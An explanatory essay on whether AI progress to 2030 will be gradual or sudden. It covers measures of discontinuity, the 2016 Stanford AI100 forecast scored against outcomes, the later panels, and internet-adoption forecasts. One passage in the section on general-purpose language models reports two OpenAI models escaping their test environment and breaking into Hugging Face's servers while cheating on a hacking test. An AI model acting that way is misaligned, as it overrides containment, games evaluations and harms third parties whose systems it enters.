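# Will AI progress to 2030 be gradual or sudden? The forecasts, their record and the policy they support

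## What gradual and sudden progress mean

In the mid-2010s, many experts shared rough expectations for the fifteen years to 2030. They thought more people would come online and artificial intelligence (AI) would get better at a widening set of tasks. But they thought nobody would build general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do (some sources call it universal AI or artificial general intelligence, AGI). They also thought nobody would build a practical quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve a useful problem that ordinary computers cannot, such as breaking a code.

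Documents from the time record parts of that picture. In the winter of 2013–14, Elon University and the Pew Internet Project, a US research group, asked internet experts and heavy users what the internet would mean for people's lives in 2025. One theme in the more than 1,500 answers was that the network might be far more advanced or much the same, but more people would certainly have access to it. Seventeen experts wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project at Stanford University. They described a field of specialised systems, each the product of years of research, and expected these to improve in a "continual, incremental way", not as a "bolt from the blue".

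If progress is gradual, a government can mostly adapt the rules it has. The Stanford panel advised starting from the principles that already work for digital technology, such as broad privacy duties with real enforcement, and letting regulators learn as the systems improve. That advice depends on regulators having time to learn. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes both cases. If AI follows the path of electricity or computing, standards, audits and liability law catch up with its harms. If it departs from that path, familiar laws could quickly become obsolete, and governments would need measures made for extreme cases: capability thresholds, staged deployment, kill switches and international coordination.

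Preparing for the wrong case does harm either way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, warns that a government that prepares too little may see dangerous systems in use without safeguards, while one that prepares too much may burden small firms, entrench large ones and discourage research. The losses from preparing too much are easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that were never attempted. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that one party could gain a decisive advantage, or one product launch could matter more than all others, only if some large jump in progress occurs. How much a government should plan for such events therefore depends on how likely a jump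 is.

### Four shapes of progress

Gradual progress means improvement that continues past trends, however steep they are. It includes steady exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. People who call progress sudden may mean several things, but the most common confusion is to apply the word to this kind of growth because it rises so sharply on an ordinary graph. On a logarithmic scale the same growth is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

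Some writers count even very fast progress as gradual. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate keeps rising. The industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia, but it fits that curve. The essay calls such trends "continuous, but fast", following the AI researcher Paul Christiano. As Sarma and colleagues report it, Christiano's own "slow" transition to advanced AI is one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

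A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure far above its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives its size in years, by taking the time the same gain would have needed at the old rate and subtracting the time it actually took. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

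AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that, because the elapsed years are subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's expected progress all at once is not a discontinuity. The jump only returns the measure to its trend. AI Impacts also excludes the first item of any new kind, because going from zero to one would count as infinitely many years of progress even when the item is uninteresting, such as the first scooter of a given brand.

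Choosing the earlier trend takes a good deal of judgement. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven jumps of more than ten years against linear or exponential trends, but none against a hyperbolic one. AI Impacts once estimated that the ratings of chess programs jumped by a bit over five years in 2007, while its later case study reports a jump of four years in 2008. So nobody can check a claim that a technology "jumped" unless it specifies the measure and the trend. AI Impacts finds that large jumps are rare.

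A change of slope is a lasting shift to a faster or slower rate of progress. It can occur with or without a jump in level (a discontinuity). In 1987 a new copper compound raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries current without resistance) by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and around that time it began rising by 5.7. AI that speeds up AI research would also produce a change of slope. AI Impacts notes that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could look like one from outside.

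The remaining case is a threshold effect, in which a smooth trend crosses some level and the consequences are sudden. Chess is the standard example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the rating of the best program on a Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. During that climb, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5, so anyone tracking only whether a machine could beat the champion would have seen a sudden change.

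General AI is a threshold without a sharp boundary. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* argues that if many narrow skills each pass gradually through the human range, at different times, general ability as their sum should not improve much faster than the individual skills. The same page also gives reasons for doubt. Chess programs gain 30 to 60 rating points with each doubling of hardware, whereas a very rough calculation puts the gain for human brains at about 300 points per doubling in size. General ability might therefore improve more with scale than chess did. The comparison of brains with chips is loose, so it is better treated as a reason not to rely too heavily on the chess record than as a forecast.

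### An invented case

Suppose a machine sorts 100 parcels an hour, its speed doubles every year, and at 1,000 parcels an hour it becomes cheaper than the people who now do the work. An inventor could make the machine eight times faster in a single day, after which the yearly doubling resumes. That gain would normally take three doublings, or three years, so this is a discontinuity of three years. Alternatively, the doubling time could fall from a year to six months without a sudden jump.

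| Time after the change | Old trend | Eightfold jump | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| One month | 106 | 848 | 112 |
| Two years | 400 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| Three years | 800 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Five years | 3,200 | 25,600 | 102,400 |
| Passes 1,000 after | 3 years 4 months | 4 months | 1 year 8 months |

After one month, the eightfold jump is obvious. The faster doubling is hard to notice, because it gives 112 parcels where the old trend gives 106, and a good week at one depot might explain the difference. The machine that jumped still doubles once a year, so it stays three years ahead of the old trend. After two years, the machine with the shorter doubling time is at four times the old trend, and the gap is still growing. A year later it catches up with the machine that jumped, and from then on it stays ahead.

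An official who waits for proof of a faster trend may accept it too late. When AI Impacts traces a historical record, its researchers generally accept a new, faster trend only after two surprising readings in a row. An official who followed that rule with one reading a year would accept the six-month doubling two years after it began, which is four months after the machine became cheaper than the staff. If the trend had not changed, the staff would face the same shock later, and anyone who extended the trend could have predicted the date more than three years ahead.

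The example also shows a weakness of counting by years. For a measure that doubles annually, a ten-year discontinuity is a jump of about a thousandfold. The eightfold jump would transform the parcel trade, yet AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity. The ten-year cut-off suits bridges and ships, but it is hard to reach in a field that moves as fast as AI.

Recent AI progress includes a small jump and a larger increase in the rate of improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of AI ability. One curve was a constant trend, and another used separate lines for models with and without "reasoning", the practice of working through a problem at length before answering. On three measures, the separate lines predicted unseen results best, with a one-off gain for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as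 steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The other three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have trained models hardest, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives the size of each effect. The best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 that September, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. That gain took under three months, but would have taken about thirteen at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for non-reasoning models. It therefore came about ten months early, though the margins of error on the scores are several points wide. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, and the extra 8 points a year soon add up to more than the original jump. Epoch AI published its test of the acceleration nineteen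 months after the acceleration began.

Makrehchi proposes five tests for whether AI progress is no longer gradual. Do simple scaling models still predict performance? Do systems improve their own training without human oversight? Do audits and incident reports still reduce harm? Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress? And do labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, or does AI overwhelm them within months? The first test is the easiest to apply and perhaps the easiest to misread, because one forecast can fail while progress remains predictable. In 2024, for example, the best scores departed from their old straight-line trend and began to follow a steeper one.

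### Capability, diffusion and social effect

AI progress can be measured in at least three ways, and the measures need not move together. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it. Diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use by people, firms and governments. Social effect is what that use does to jobs, output, security and the balance of power. Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions. In their account, a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then enters widely used products, and then has effects on society that are large enough to measure.

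If the inventor of the faster sorting machine tells nobody, capability has jumped by three years of progress but the depots work as they did before. Electricity had a similar delay, with productivity gains across US manufacturing coming two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. A technology can also spread widely before it has much effect on society. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but research on Danish workers found minimal effects on the wider economy through early 2024. If firms adopt each modest improvement immediately, the economy could change a great deal without any jump in capability.

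Two forecasters can therefore appear to disagree and both be right. A computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 are predicting different events, as Sarma and colleagues point out. The distinction between capability and effects determines which signal each government department should watch. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat from the day it exists, so security policy has to follow capability. Policy on jobs and training can follow observed effects, provided that retraining schemes and unemployment insurance, which take years to set up, are already in place.

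### Ways of forecasting

Forecasters use seven main methods on these questions. An expert panel meets, argues and publishes a joint view, as the Stanford panel did. In a survey, many people answer the same questions separately, and the results show the spread of their answers. In a tournament, participants give probabilities on questions with a definite outcome and are scored afterwards; those who do well over many questions, mostly geopolitical ones, are called superforecasters. A base rate is the frequency of an event in similar past cases, such as how often earlier technologies jumped ahead of their trends. Trend extension continues a measured curve into the future. A model specifies how causes such as computing power and research effort produce capability, and forecasters use it to calculate a date. A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to test plans against it, without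 predicting that it will happen.

The methods differ in how well they can predict a break in a trend. Trend extension assumes the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a jump or a stall, although Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power among the more robust signals. They suggest that scenarios and other narrative methods may better help people think about breaks, and they rate precise dates among the least reliable signals, whatever the method. Most of the methods forecast capability. Far fewer forecasts directly address diffusion or social effects, which most ministries have to deal with.

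## The 2016 Stanford forecast of life with AI in 2030

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* tries to describe how ordinary people will live with AI, as well as what machines will be able to do, which is the focus of most AI forecasts. A panel of seventeen wrote it, the first appointed by the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which began in autumn 2014. A standing committee of researchers appoints a new panel every five years and plans to continue for at least a century. The study grew out of a smaller exercise in 2008–09, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, brought AI researchers together with scholars of law, philosophy and cognitive science to discuss where the field was heading.

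### How the panel worked

The standing committee set the panel's task in summer 2015 and recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, as chair. Most members worked on AI at universities or companies, but the panel also included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo. It started work that autumn and published its report in September 2016.

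The committee chose life in 2030 as the subject, rather than a survey of research fields, because the uses of AI would affect one another and interact with other changes in society. It left out military uses and limited the study to a typical North American city, since cities around the world differ too much for one panel to cover. The 2016 panel examined eight domains: transport, home and service robots, health care, education, poor communities, public safety, employment and entertainment. In each, it looked back fifteen years and forward fifteen.

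Surveys of AI researchers from the same period gave probabilities, but the panel wrote only that things "will" happen or are "likely" or "unlikely". It also presented a single view, so readers cannot tell how confident the members were or where they disagreed. Readers can check whether a predicted event happened, but not whether the events the panel called likely happened about as often as that word implies. The standing committee expected later readers to make such checks, and hoped the report would be useful for its failures as well as its successes.

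### The case for gradual progress

The panel argued from the AI systems of 2016, which were specialised and slow to build. None of the approaches it considered amounted to a general-purpose AI, and progress was uneven because each domain had its own obstacle. Cars and robots needed reliable hardware, for example, and medical systems needed doctors' cooperation.

When AI systems take years to build, society has warning. If a company is developing a machine to read X-rays, hospitals, regulators and radiologists can see it coming, and its success does little to help anyone build a machine lawyer. The panel expected new techniques to build on existing ones, which would make it easier for people to adapt.

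The panel also said that nobody had developed a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that nobody was likely to do so soon. It therefore found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

The panel concluded that advances would arrive gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves". This claim covers only techniques, and the panel accepted that a small improvement in methods, computing power or data could occasionally cross a threshold and lead to a transformative application. Its history of the driverless car is an example. In 2004 the US military research agency DARPA held a desert contest for driverless vehicles, which no team completed. Over the next eight years, better sensors and machine learning brought what the panel called surprising progress, and by 2016 Google's cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles. The panel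 thought that such cars, once safe enough, might enter daily life suddenly enough to surprise the public.

The argument therefore depends mostly on each application needing years of work. If one system can take on many tasks without being built separately for each, much of the warning disappears, even if that system improved smoothly.

The history of AI gave the panel good reason to be cautious. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do within twenty years. He had some grounds for confidence, since he and Allen Newell had already built programs that proved mathematical theorems. But according to the 2016 panel, the field still had no significant practical successes in the 1980s. Interest fell and funding dried up in the middle of that decade, when Simon's twenty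 years ran out.

Simon was not unusual. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, more than a third of which put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates looked much like amateurs', and then-current predictions looked much like those that had already failed. This is a strong reason to distrust any particular date, but much weaker evidence that general AI is far away, because a habit of guessing "about twenty years" contains little information either way. The 2016 panel avoided this problem by giving no date for general AI, but it also didn't tell readers what would show that its picture of specialised systems was out of date.

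### The forecast against the record

The table lists the panel's more checkable claims. "Early" means a development came sooner than the panel expected. "Late" means it came later than expected or has yet to come, and "missed" means the panel did not foresee it or expected the opposite. "Holding" means events so far fit the forecast, but the period it covers has not ended.

| Domain | What the panel wrote or cited | Late 2026 |
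|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Wide adoption by 2020 (an outside forecast that the panel cited) | Late |
| Driverless cars | Flying passenger drones will not be a common means of transport by 2030 | Holding |
| Home robots | Research on robot arms will reach the home "perhaps around 2025" | Late |
| Home robots | Cost and hardware will limit robots to narrow uses | Holding |
| Health | No fully automated radiology by 2030, but machines that sort or double-check images | Holding |
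| Education | Much wider use of AI teaching tools by 2030, alongside human teachers | Early |
| Employment | AI is "poised" to replace taxi and truck drivers | Late |
| Employment | People will concentrate on complex reasoning and creative expression | Missed |
| Media | New tools will let amateurs make high-quality work | Early |
| Media | No discussion of forged photographs, voices and videos | Missed |

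Several of the figures for recent years come from the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics. The idea for it came out of AI100, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

**Driverless cars.** The panel was known for its caution, but it was most optimistic about cars, where it had just seen the fastest progress. It wrote that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace" and that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete, and it cited a forecast of ten million driverless cars on the road by 2020. Campus Technology's *Stanford 2025 AI Index Reveals Surge in Adoption, Investment, and Global Impact* (2025) reports that the American company Waymo and the Chinese service Apollo Go were providing tens of thousands of rides a week in early 2025. A few thousand cars can supply that many rides, which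 is far short of ten million. The technology works and the services have grown out of trials, but the panel was too hopeful, and a city without traffic jams by 2030 looks very unlikely.

**Home robots.** People had bought sixteen million Roomba vacuum cleaners since 2002, but few of the other home robots that engineers expected had appeared. The panel blamed the difficulty of building reliable, affordable hardware. The AI Index for 2026 supports that judgement. Robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in software simulations but only 12% of real household tasks, according to its figures as reported in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *গণিত অলিম্পিয়াডের প্রশ্নের সমাধান করলেও এনালগ ঘড়ির সময় বলতে পারে না এআই*.

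**Health.** The panel's specific forecast for radiology has done well. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). The AI's role in the trial was close to the sorting and double-checking that the panel described. The panel also complained that the US Food and Drug Administration was slow to approve diagnostic software. In 2023 the agency approved 223 medical devices that use AI, according to Campus Technology. AI can also save doctors up to 83% of the time they spend writing notes. But the research behind clinical AI is limited. Of more than 500 studies that the AI Index examined, only 5% used data from real patients, according to Prothom Alo.

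**Education.** In 2016 schools were slow to adopt AI because they lacked money and solid evidence that it helped students learn. The panel expected use to grow considerably by 2030 if teachers could combine it with in-person lessons. Four in five US students now use AI for schoolwork, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), though wide use does not show that they learn more. Only half of middle and high schools have a policy on it, and just 6% of teachers call those policies clear. The panel had pictured schools choosing and buying purpose-built tutors, but students began using general chatbots, which require no school budget or proof of benefit. The obstacles the panel identified therefore mostly held back institutions.

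**Employment.** The panel expected AI to replace tasks more than jobs in the near term, and expected employment to change gradually. That may still prove right. Some studies find that young people's employment has fallen behind in some jobs exposed to AI, while others find little or no effect. But the exposed jobs include programming and customer service, whereas the panel's leading examples were taxi and truck drivers. Its larger error was about which work would be left for people. According to the third AI100 panel, which reported in November 2026, AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, all fields that people had believed to be beyond its reach (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

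**Media.** The 2016 panel expected simple tools for composing music and making films, and entertainment systems that would converse in an increasingly human way. Both arrived well before 2030. The panel worried that media companies could control what each person sees, but it did not discuss what would happen once anyone could forge recordings. The 2026 panel regards this as the end of a century in which people could generally trust photographs and recordings as evidence. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports some of the 2026 panel's figures. Fake intimate images made without consent increased by 1,600% between 2023 and 2025. Americans lost almost $21 billion to scams and internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The panel attributes much of that increase to AI, but the total covers all internet crime and does not measure AI's contribution.

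The panel's forecasts tended to be about right or too optimistic where AI needed reliable hardware or the consent of an institution. Change tended to come sooner than the panel expected, and often in a form it had not described, where AI needed only software and a willing user.

### General-purpose language models

The panel saw that computers were getting better with language. One in five of Google's mobile searches was by voice, real-time translation had been demonstrated, and researchers were starting to build systems that could hold a dialogue. But the panel treated language as one specialised field among many. It did not foresee that a single model, trained mainly to predict text, would be able to translate, tutor, write software and draft a legal letter.

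The 2016 forecast could not have described the technology behind these models, because Google researchers introduced their neural-network design, the transformer, in 2017. The forecast also discussed end-to-end deep learning, in which one neural network learns a whole task from data, without hand-written rules for its parts. The panel expected practitioners to run into the "inevitable limitations" of this approach and to revive some of the older forms of AI. Over the following decade, developers instead made neural networks much larger and trained them on far more data. Smith reports that the 2026 panel credits this scaling with the chief advances in generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound).

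The 2016 panel considered scaling in a limited sense. It listed "large-scale machine learning" first among eleven active research areas. By this it meant methods that could handle very large data sets, for example by passing over the data only once. It did not suggest that a larger network might become more general.

General-purpose models undermined the premise that supported most of the argument. A company that wants an AI tutor or an AI paralegal can now start from a model that already has most of the ability it needs. The company may still need months or years to make the product reliable and win users' trust. But work on many applications can now start at the same time, and people can try the model on a new task before any company has built a product for it.

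The panel could still be right that techniques improve gradually. Language models could have improved smoothly and still crossed the threshold of usefulness in classrooms, offices and studios at about the same time. The panel had allowed for such threshold effects, but only within a single application such as driving.

The premise about long-term goals is harder to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. According to Infobae, nobody had ordered them to do this. The models were trying to cheat in a test of their hacking skills. Cheating in one test is not a long-term goal, so the panel's premise may still be true as worded. The panel also thought it unlikely that near-term systems would choose by themselves to harm people, and breaking into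 a company's servers is not quite the same as choosing to harm people. But the incident makes the premise less reassuring, because it shows that a system without long-term goals can still do damage nobody asked for.

### The policy that followed from the forecast

The 2016 panel made three general recommendations. Governments at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI, because officials without it might block a useful application or approve a dangerous one because a company said it was safe. Governments should also remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security and social effects of AI. The panel was particularly concerned about two US laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which left it unclear whether outsiders could lawfully take a company's system apart to test it. Finally, the panel asked for more public and private money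 for studies of AI's effects on society.

The report advised against a general law on AI. The panel argued that AI has no clear definition and that the risks of a medical device differ greatly from those of a trading program. It concluded that regulators of health, aviation and finance should each handle AI in their own field.

The panel relied on a comparison of privacy rules in the United States and four European countries to judge how AI should be regulated. Spain and France had strict, detailed rules, and companies there concentrated on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany set vaguer goals but backed them with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there hired privacy staff and took more responsibility. The panel feared that alarm about AI would push governments towards the stricter model, and warned that rules that stifled innovation would be counterproductive.

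The White House drew a similar conclusion a month later. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), a committee of the National Science and Technology Council agreed with the prevailing expert view that general AI was at least decades away. It held that long-term worries about such systems should have little effect on current policy, mainly because the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the worries were justified. It still advised officials to monitor AI progress and report on milestones.

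That reasoning is sound if the warning comes early enough for policy to change. The advice to regulate sector by sector depends more heavily on the forecast. A system that does one job has an obvious regulator, but a language model that answers medical questions, drafts contracts and writes code falls partly under several agencies, none of which necessarily oversees the model itself. The 2016 panel discussed a similar problem with ordinary software, which developers often assemble from shared components. It thought it impractical to hold every component's maker to the standards of the most critical uses, and unwise to allow unregulated components in those uses, but it did not resolve the dilemma.

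The recommendations on expertise and outside testing have aged better, because they do not depend on how fast AI improves. A government that had followed them in 2016 would have been better prepared for general-purpose models, which nobody on the panel had predicted.

### The panels of 2021 and 2026

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the next panel, which published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. The panel dropped the 2016 report's focus on a North American city and answered a set of standing questions, so that later panels could answer the same questions and compare their answers. Fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the panel judged that the field was still far from fully general AI, though it saw progress, including transformers that learn from large amounts of unlabelled data.

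The 2021 panel had less excuse than its predecessor for underestimating language models. In 2020, OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could write passable prose and simple code, and OpenAI researchers had shown that a language model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power grow. The curve did not show which skills would emerge when, but it was a reason to expect further gains from scaling.

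The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel, which answers twelve standing questions in 127 pages. The panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and writes that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. It expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also finds that most forecasters expected slower progress over the previous eighteen months than occurred.

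Wooldridge gave a talk on the report at Stanford on 18 November. According to the announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the talk was to end with the 2021 panel's predictions and the question of why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The 2016 report suggests part of an answer. The 2016 panel knew how much labour each AI system had taken to build and projected that experience forward, but did not measure how ability grew with data and computing power. Such experience helps in judging how hard a robot arm or a hospital system will be to deploy, and the panel did fairly well on both, but it is a poor guide when a new method removes much of the labour.

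The 2026 panel thinks that scaling is running into shortages of data and computing power. This claim should be treated with some care because it resembles the 2016 expectation that deep learning would meet its limits. But the newer claim is more moderate. Smith reports that the panel expects the frontier to shift towards reasoning and towards using more computing power when a model answers, and does not predict a halt. Epoch AI found that capability has risen faster since reasoning models appeared, which suggests that this shift has not slowed progress so far.

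Money may be a firmer limit. The panel describes investment in AI infrastructure as unprecedented in scale and speed, and notes fears of a financial bubble. It also says AI "is not yet paying its way", a line Constantin (2026) puts in the headline of *Stanford AI100 report*. If investors lose patience, computing power could grow more slowly even while the methods still work.

The 2016 panel feared that a misinformed public would demand harmful regulation. The 2026 panel writes that AI is reshaping billions of lives while the public has had little say in its development. It finds governance fragmented and increasingly tied to national security, and it describes military AI, which the first panel left out, as a transformative force in active conflicts. According to Infobae, 56% of experts but only 17% of the US public expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years.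 The 2026 panel asks societies to decide the direction of AI collectively.

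## Forecasts of how many people would be online

Forecasts of internet access take less judgement to score than most of the 2016 panel's claims about AI, because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates the number of users every year. Several prominent people and organisations also included dates and percentages in their forecasts in the 2010s, which makes those forecasts fairly easy to score.

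### The yearly counts

ITU counts as a user anyone who has gone online in the last three months, from any place and on any device, as Our World in Data's *Share of the population using the Internet* (2026) explains. This definition is generous, and ITU itself warned in *2.9 billion people still offline* (2021) that many hundreds of millions of these users might connect only occasionally, or on a shared device.

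By this definition, 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, were online in 2026. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) summarises the source of this figure, the latest edition of ITU's annual *Facts and Figures*. The last two columns of the table use ITU's latest estimates.

| Year | Users, first estimate | Users, latest estimate | Share online | People offline |
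|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.2 billion | 3.0 billion | 40% | 4.5 billion |
| 2021 | 4.9 billion | 5.1 billion | 64% | 2.9 billion |
| 2022 | 5.3 billion | 5.4 billion | 67% | 2.7 billion |
| 2024 | 5.5 billion | 5.8 billion | 71% | 2.3 billion |
| 2025 | 6.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 74% | 2.1 billion |
| 2026 | 6.3 billion | – | 76% | 2.0 billion |

The latest estimates for 2015 to 2024 come from ITU's 2025 edition. *Digital Growth Continues but Leaves the Poorest Far Behind* (Asim BN, 2025) reproduces that edition's yearly series, which matches the figures on ITU's pages for 2020, 2024 and 2025.

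ITU's revisions can be larger than a year of real growth. *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) reported that about 240 million people had come online that year and that ITU had raised its estimate for 2024 by 300 million. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) explains why the estimates change. Few countries pay for household surveys, and the results can take two years or more to appear, so ITU fills the gaps with models. It estimates the newest year from each country's past growth and the growth of countries with similar levels of use. This method tends to make the newest figure follow the past trend, so a real jump might become visible only in later editions.

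The gap between rich and poor countries is wide, but its exact size is uncertain. In the 2026 edition, 93% of people in high-income countries are online, against 32% in low-income countries. A year earlier, ITU gave 94% and 23%. Low-income countries can hardly have gained nine points in a year, because ITU put growth in the least developed countries, a similar group, at 7.4% in 2025, which would add less than two points to a base of 23%. Most of the difference must therefore come from new data or changes in the list of low-income countries. The estimate for Africa fell, from 40% for 2022 in ITU's *Internet surge slows, leaving 2.7 billion people offline in 2022* (2022) to 36% for 2025, although nothing suggests that Africans were leaving the internet.

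The long-run rise in internet use is clearer. ITU's *ICT Facts & Figures* (2015) estimated that 9.5% of people in the least developed countries were online. Ten years later, the agency's figure was 34%.

### What forecasters expected

The boldest forecast came from Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who wrote on Twitter in April 2013 that by the end of the decade "everyone on Earth will be connected". Quartz (2013) reported the forecast and objected that only 11% of the 1.5 billion people in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh were online, and only 1% of people in Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Schmidt's book with Jared Cohen, *The New Digital Age*, was slightly more careful and forecast nearly 8 billion users by 2025 if technology kept its pace. In 2020, 60% of the world was online, and in 2025 there were 6.1 billion users.

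International bodies set targets that were almost as ambitious. In 2011 the Broadband Commission, which ITU runs with the UN's cultural agency UNESCO, called for 60% of the world to be online by 2015, but the actual share was 40%. In September 2015 the UN's members agreed to strive for universal and affordable access in the least developed countries by 2020. About a quarter of people in those countries were online in 2021, according to an open letter from the Broadband Commission (2021).

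People may set targets to encourage effort, so a missed target is not necessarily a forecasting error. Actual forecasts from the same circles were too pessimistic. The Broadband Commission's *Key Findings* (2015) judged that the world was unlikely to have 4 billion users before 2020, or 60% of people online before 2021. The world passed the first mark in 2019 and the second in 2020. These errors are small and, given the size of ITU's revisions, may not be errors at all.

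The Alliance for Affordable Internet (A4AI), a coalition of companies, governments and charities, missed by more. Its *2015-16 Affordability Report* forecast that 53% of the world and 16% of people in the least developed countries would be online in 2020. The actual shares were about 60% and 25%. The report also predicted that, if trends at the time continued, the least developed countries would not reach universal access until 2042.

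Both organisations had noticed that growth was slowing. A4AI's figures showed the number of users growing by 7.4% in 2014 and 6.9% in 2015. But percentage growth normally falls as the base gets larger, and the share of the world's population online was about to start rising by more percentage points a year.

### The S-curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of their use looks like a stretched S. At the start, connections are expensive and there is little to do online. As prices fall and networks expand, each new user gives others another reason to join. Growth slows once those still offline are poorer, more rural or less literate than those who have joined. In 2015 the Broadband Commission expected later users to be less urban and less educated, and to speak languages with little online content. By 2022 ITU was finding the fastest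 growth in the least connected regions, which it called a "typical diffusion pattern".

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, on which the ratio of people online to people offline grows by the same factor every year. That ratio was 0.66 in 2015 (39.9% online, 60.1% offline) and 1.17 in 2019 (53.9% online, 46.1% offline), so it grew by about 15.2% a year. At that rate it would reach 5.54 in 2030, with 84.7% of people online. A straight line through the 2015 and 2019 shares rises by 3.5 percentage points a year.

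| Year | ITU's estimate | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 39.9% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| 2019 | 53.9% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| 2020 | 60.1% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| 2022 | 67.0% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| 2025 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 74.9% |
| 2026 | 76% | 75.9% | 78.4% |
| 2030 | – | 84.7% | 92.4% |

Both fitted points are from before the pandemic, so the later years are a fair test. For 2026 the S-curve matches ITU's estimate to within rounding, while the straight line is already more than two points too high. By 2030 the line would be nearly eight points above the curve, a difference of about 640 million people at today's population, and in 2033 it would be above 100%. The line is too high because its slope comes from the fast middle of the curve. A new line at last year's pace of about two points a year gives 84% for 2030, so straight lines work well enough over a few years if the forecaster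 keeps redrawing them.

The fit is only approximate. A logistic curve takes as long to rise from 25% to 50% as from 50% to 75%, but the world took ten years for the first rise and seven for the second, according to the dates in ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026). A curve through the figures for 2005 and 2015 gives 82% for 2030. ITU treats 95% as universal because some people may never want to connect, as it explains in *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), and a curve that levels off at 95% also gives roughly 82%. A forecast of 82% to 85% seems reasonable.

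Even a crude curve would have given a more accurate forecast in 2013 than Schmidt's. Fitted to ITU's revised figures for 2005 and 2013, it gives 58% of people online in 2020, within two points of the outcome and about 40 points below his forecast.

The same method suggests that A4AI's date of 2042, which seemed gloomy in 2016, may be a little optimistic, whereas its forecasts for 2020 were too pessimistic. If the share of people online in the least developed countries continues along a curve through 9.5% in 2015 and 34% in 2025, it will reach 95% in about 2048. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different editions.

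### The pandemic and satellites

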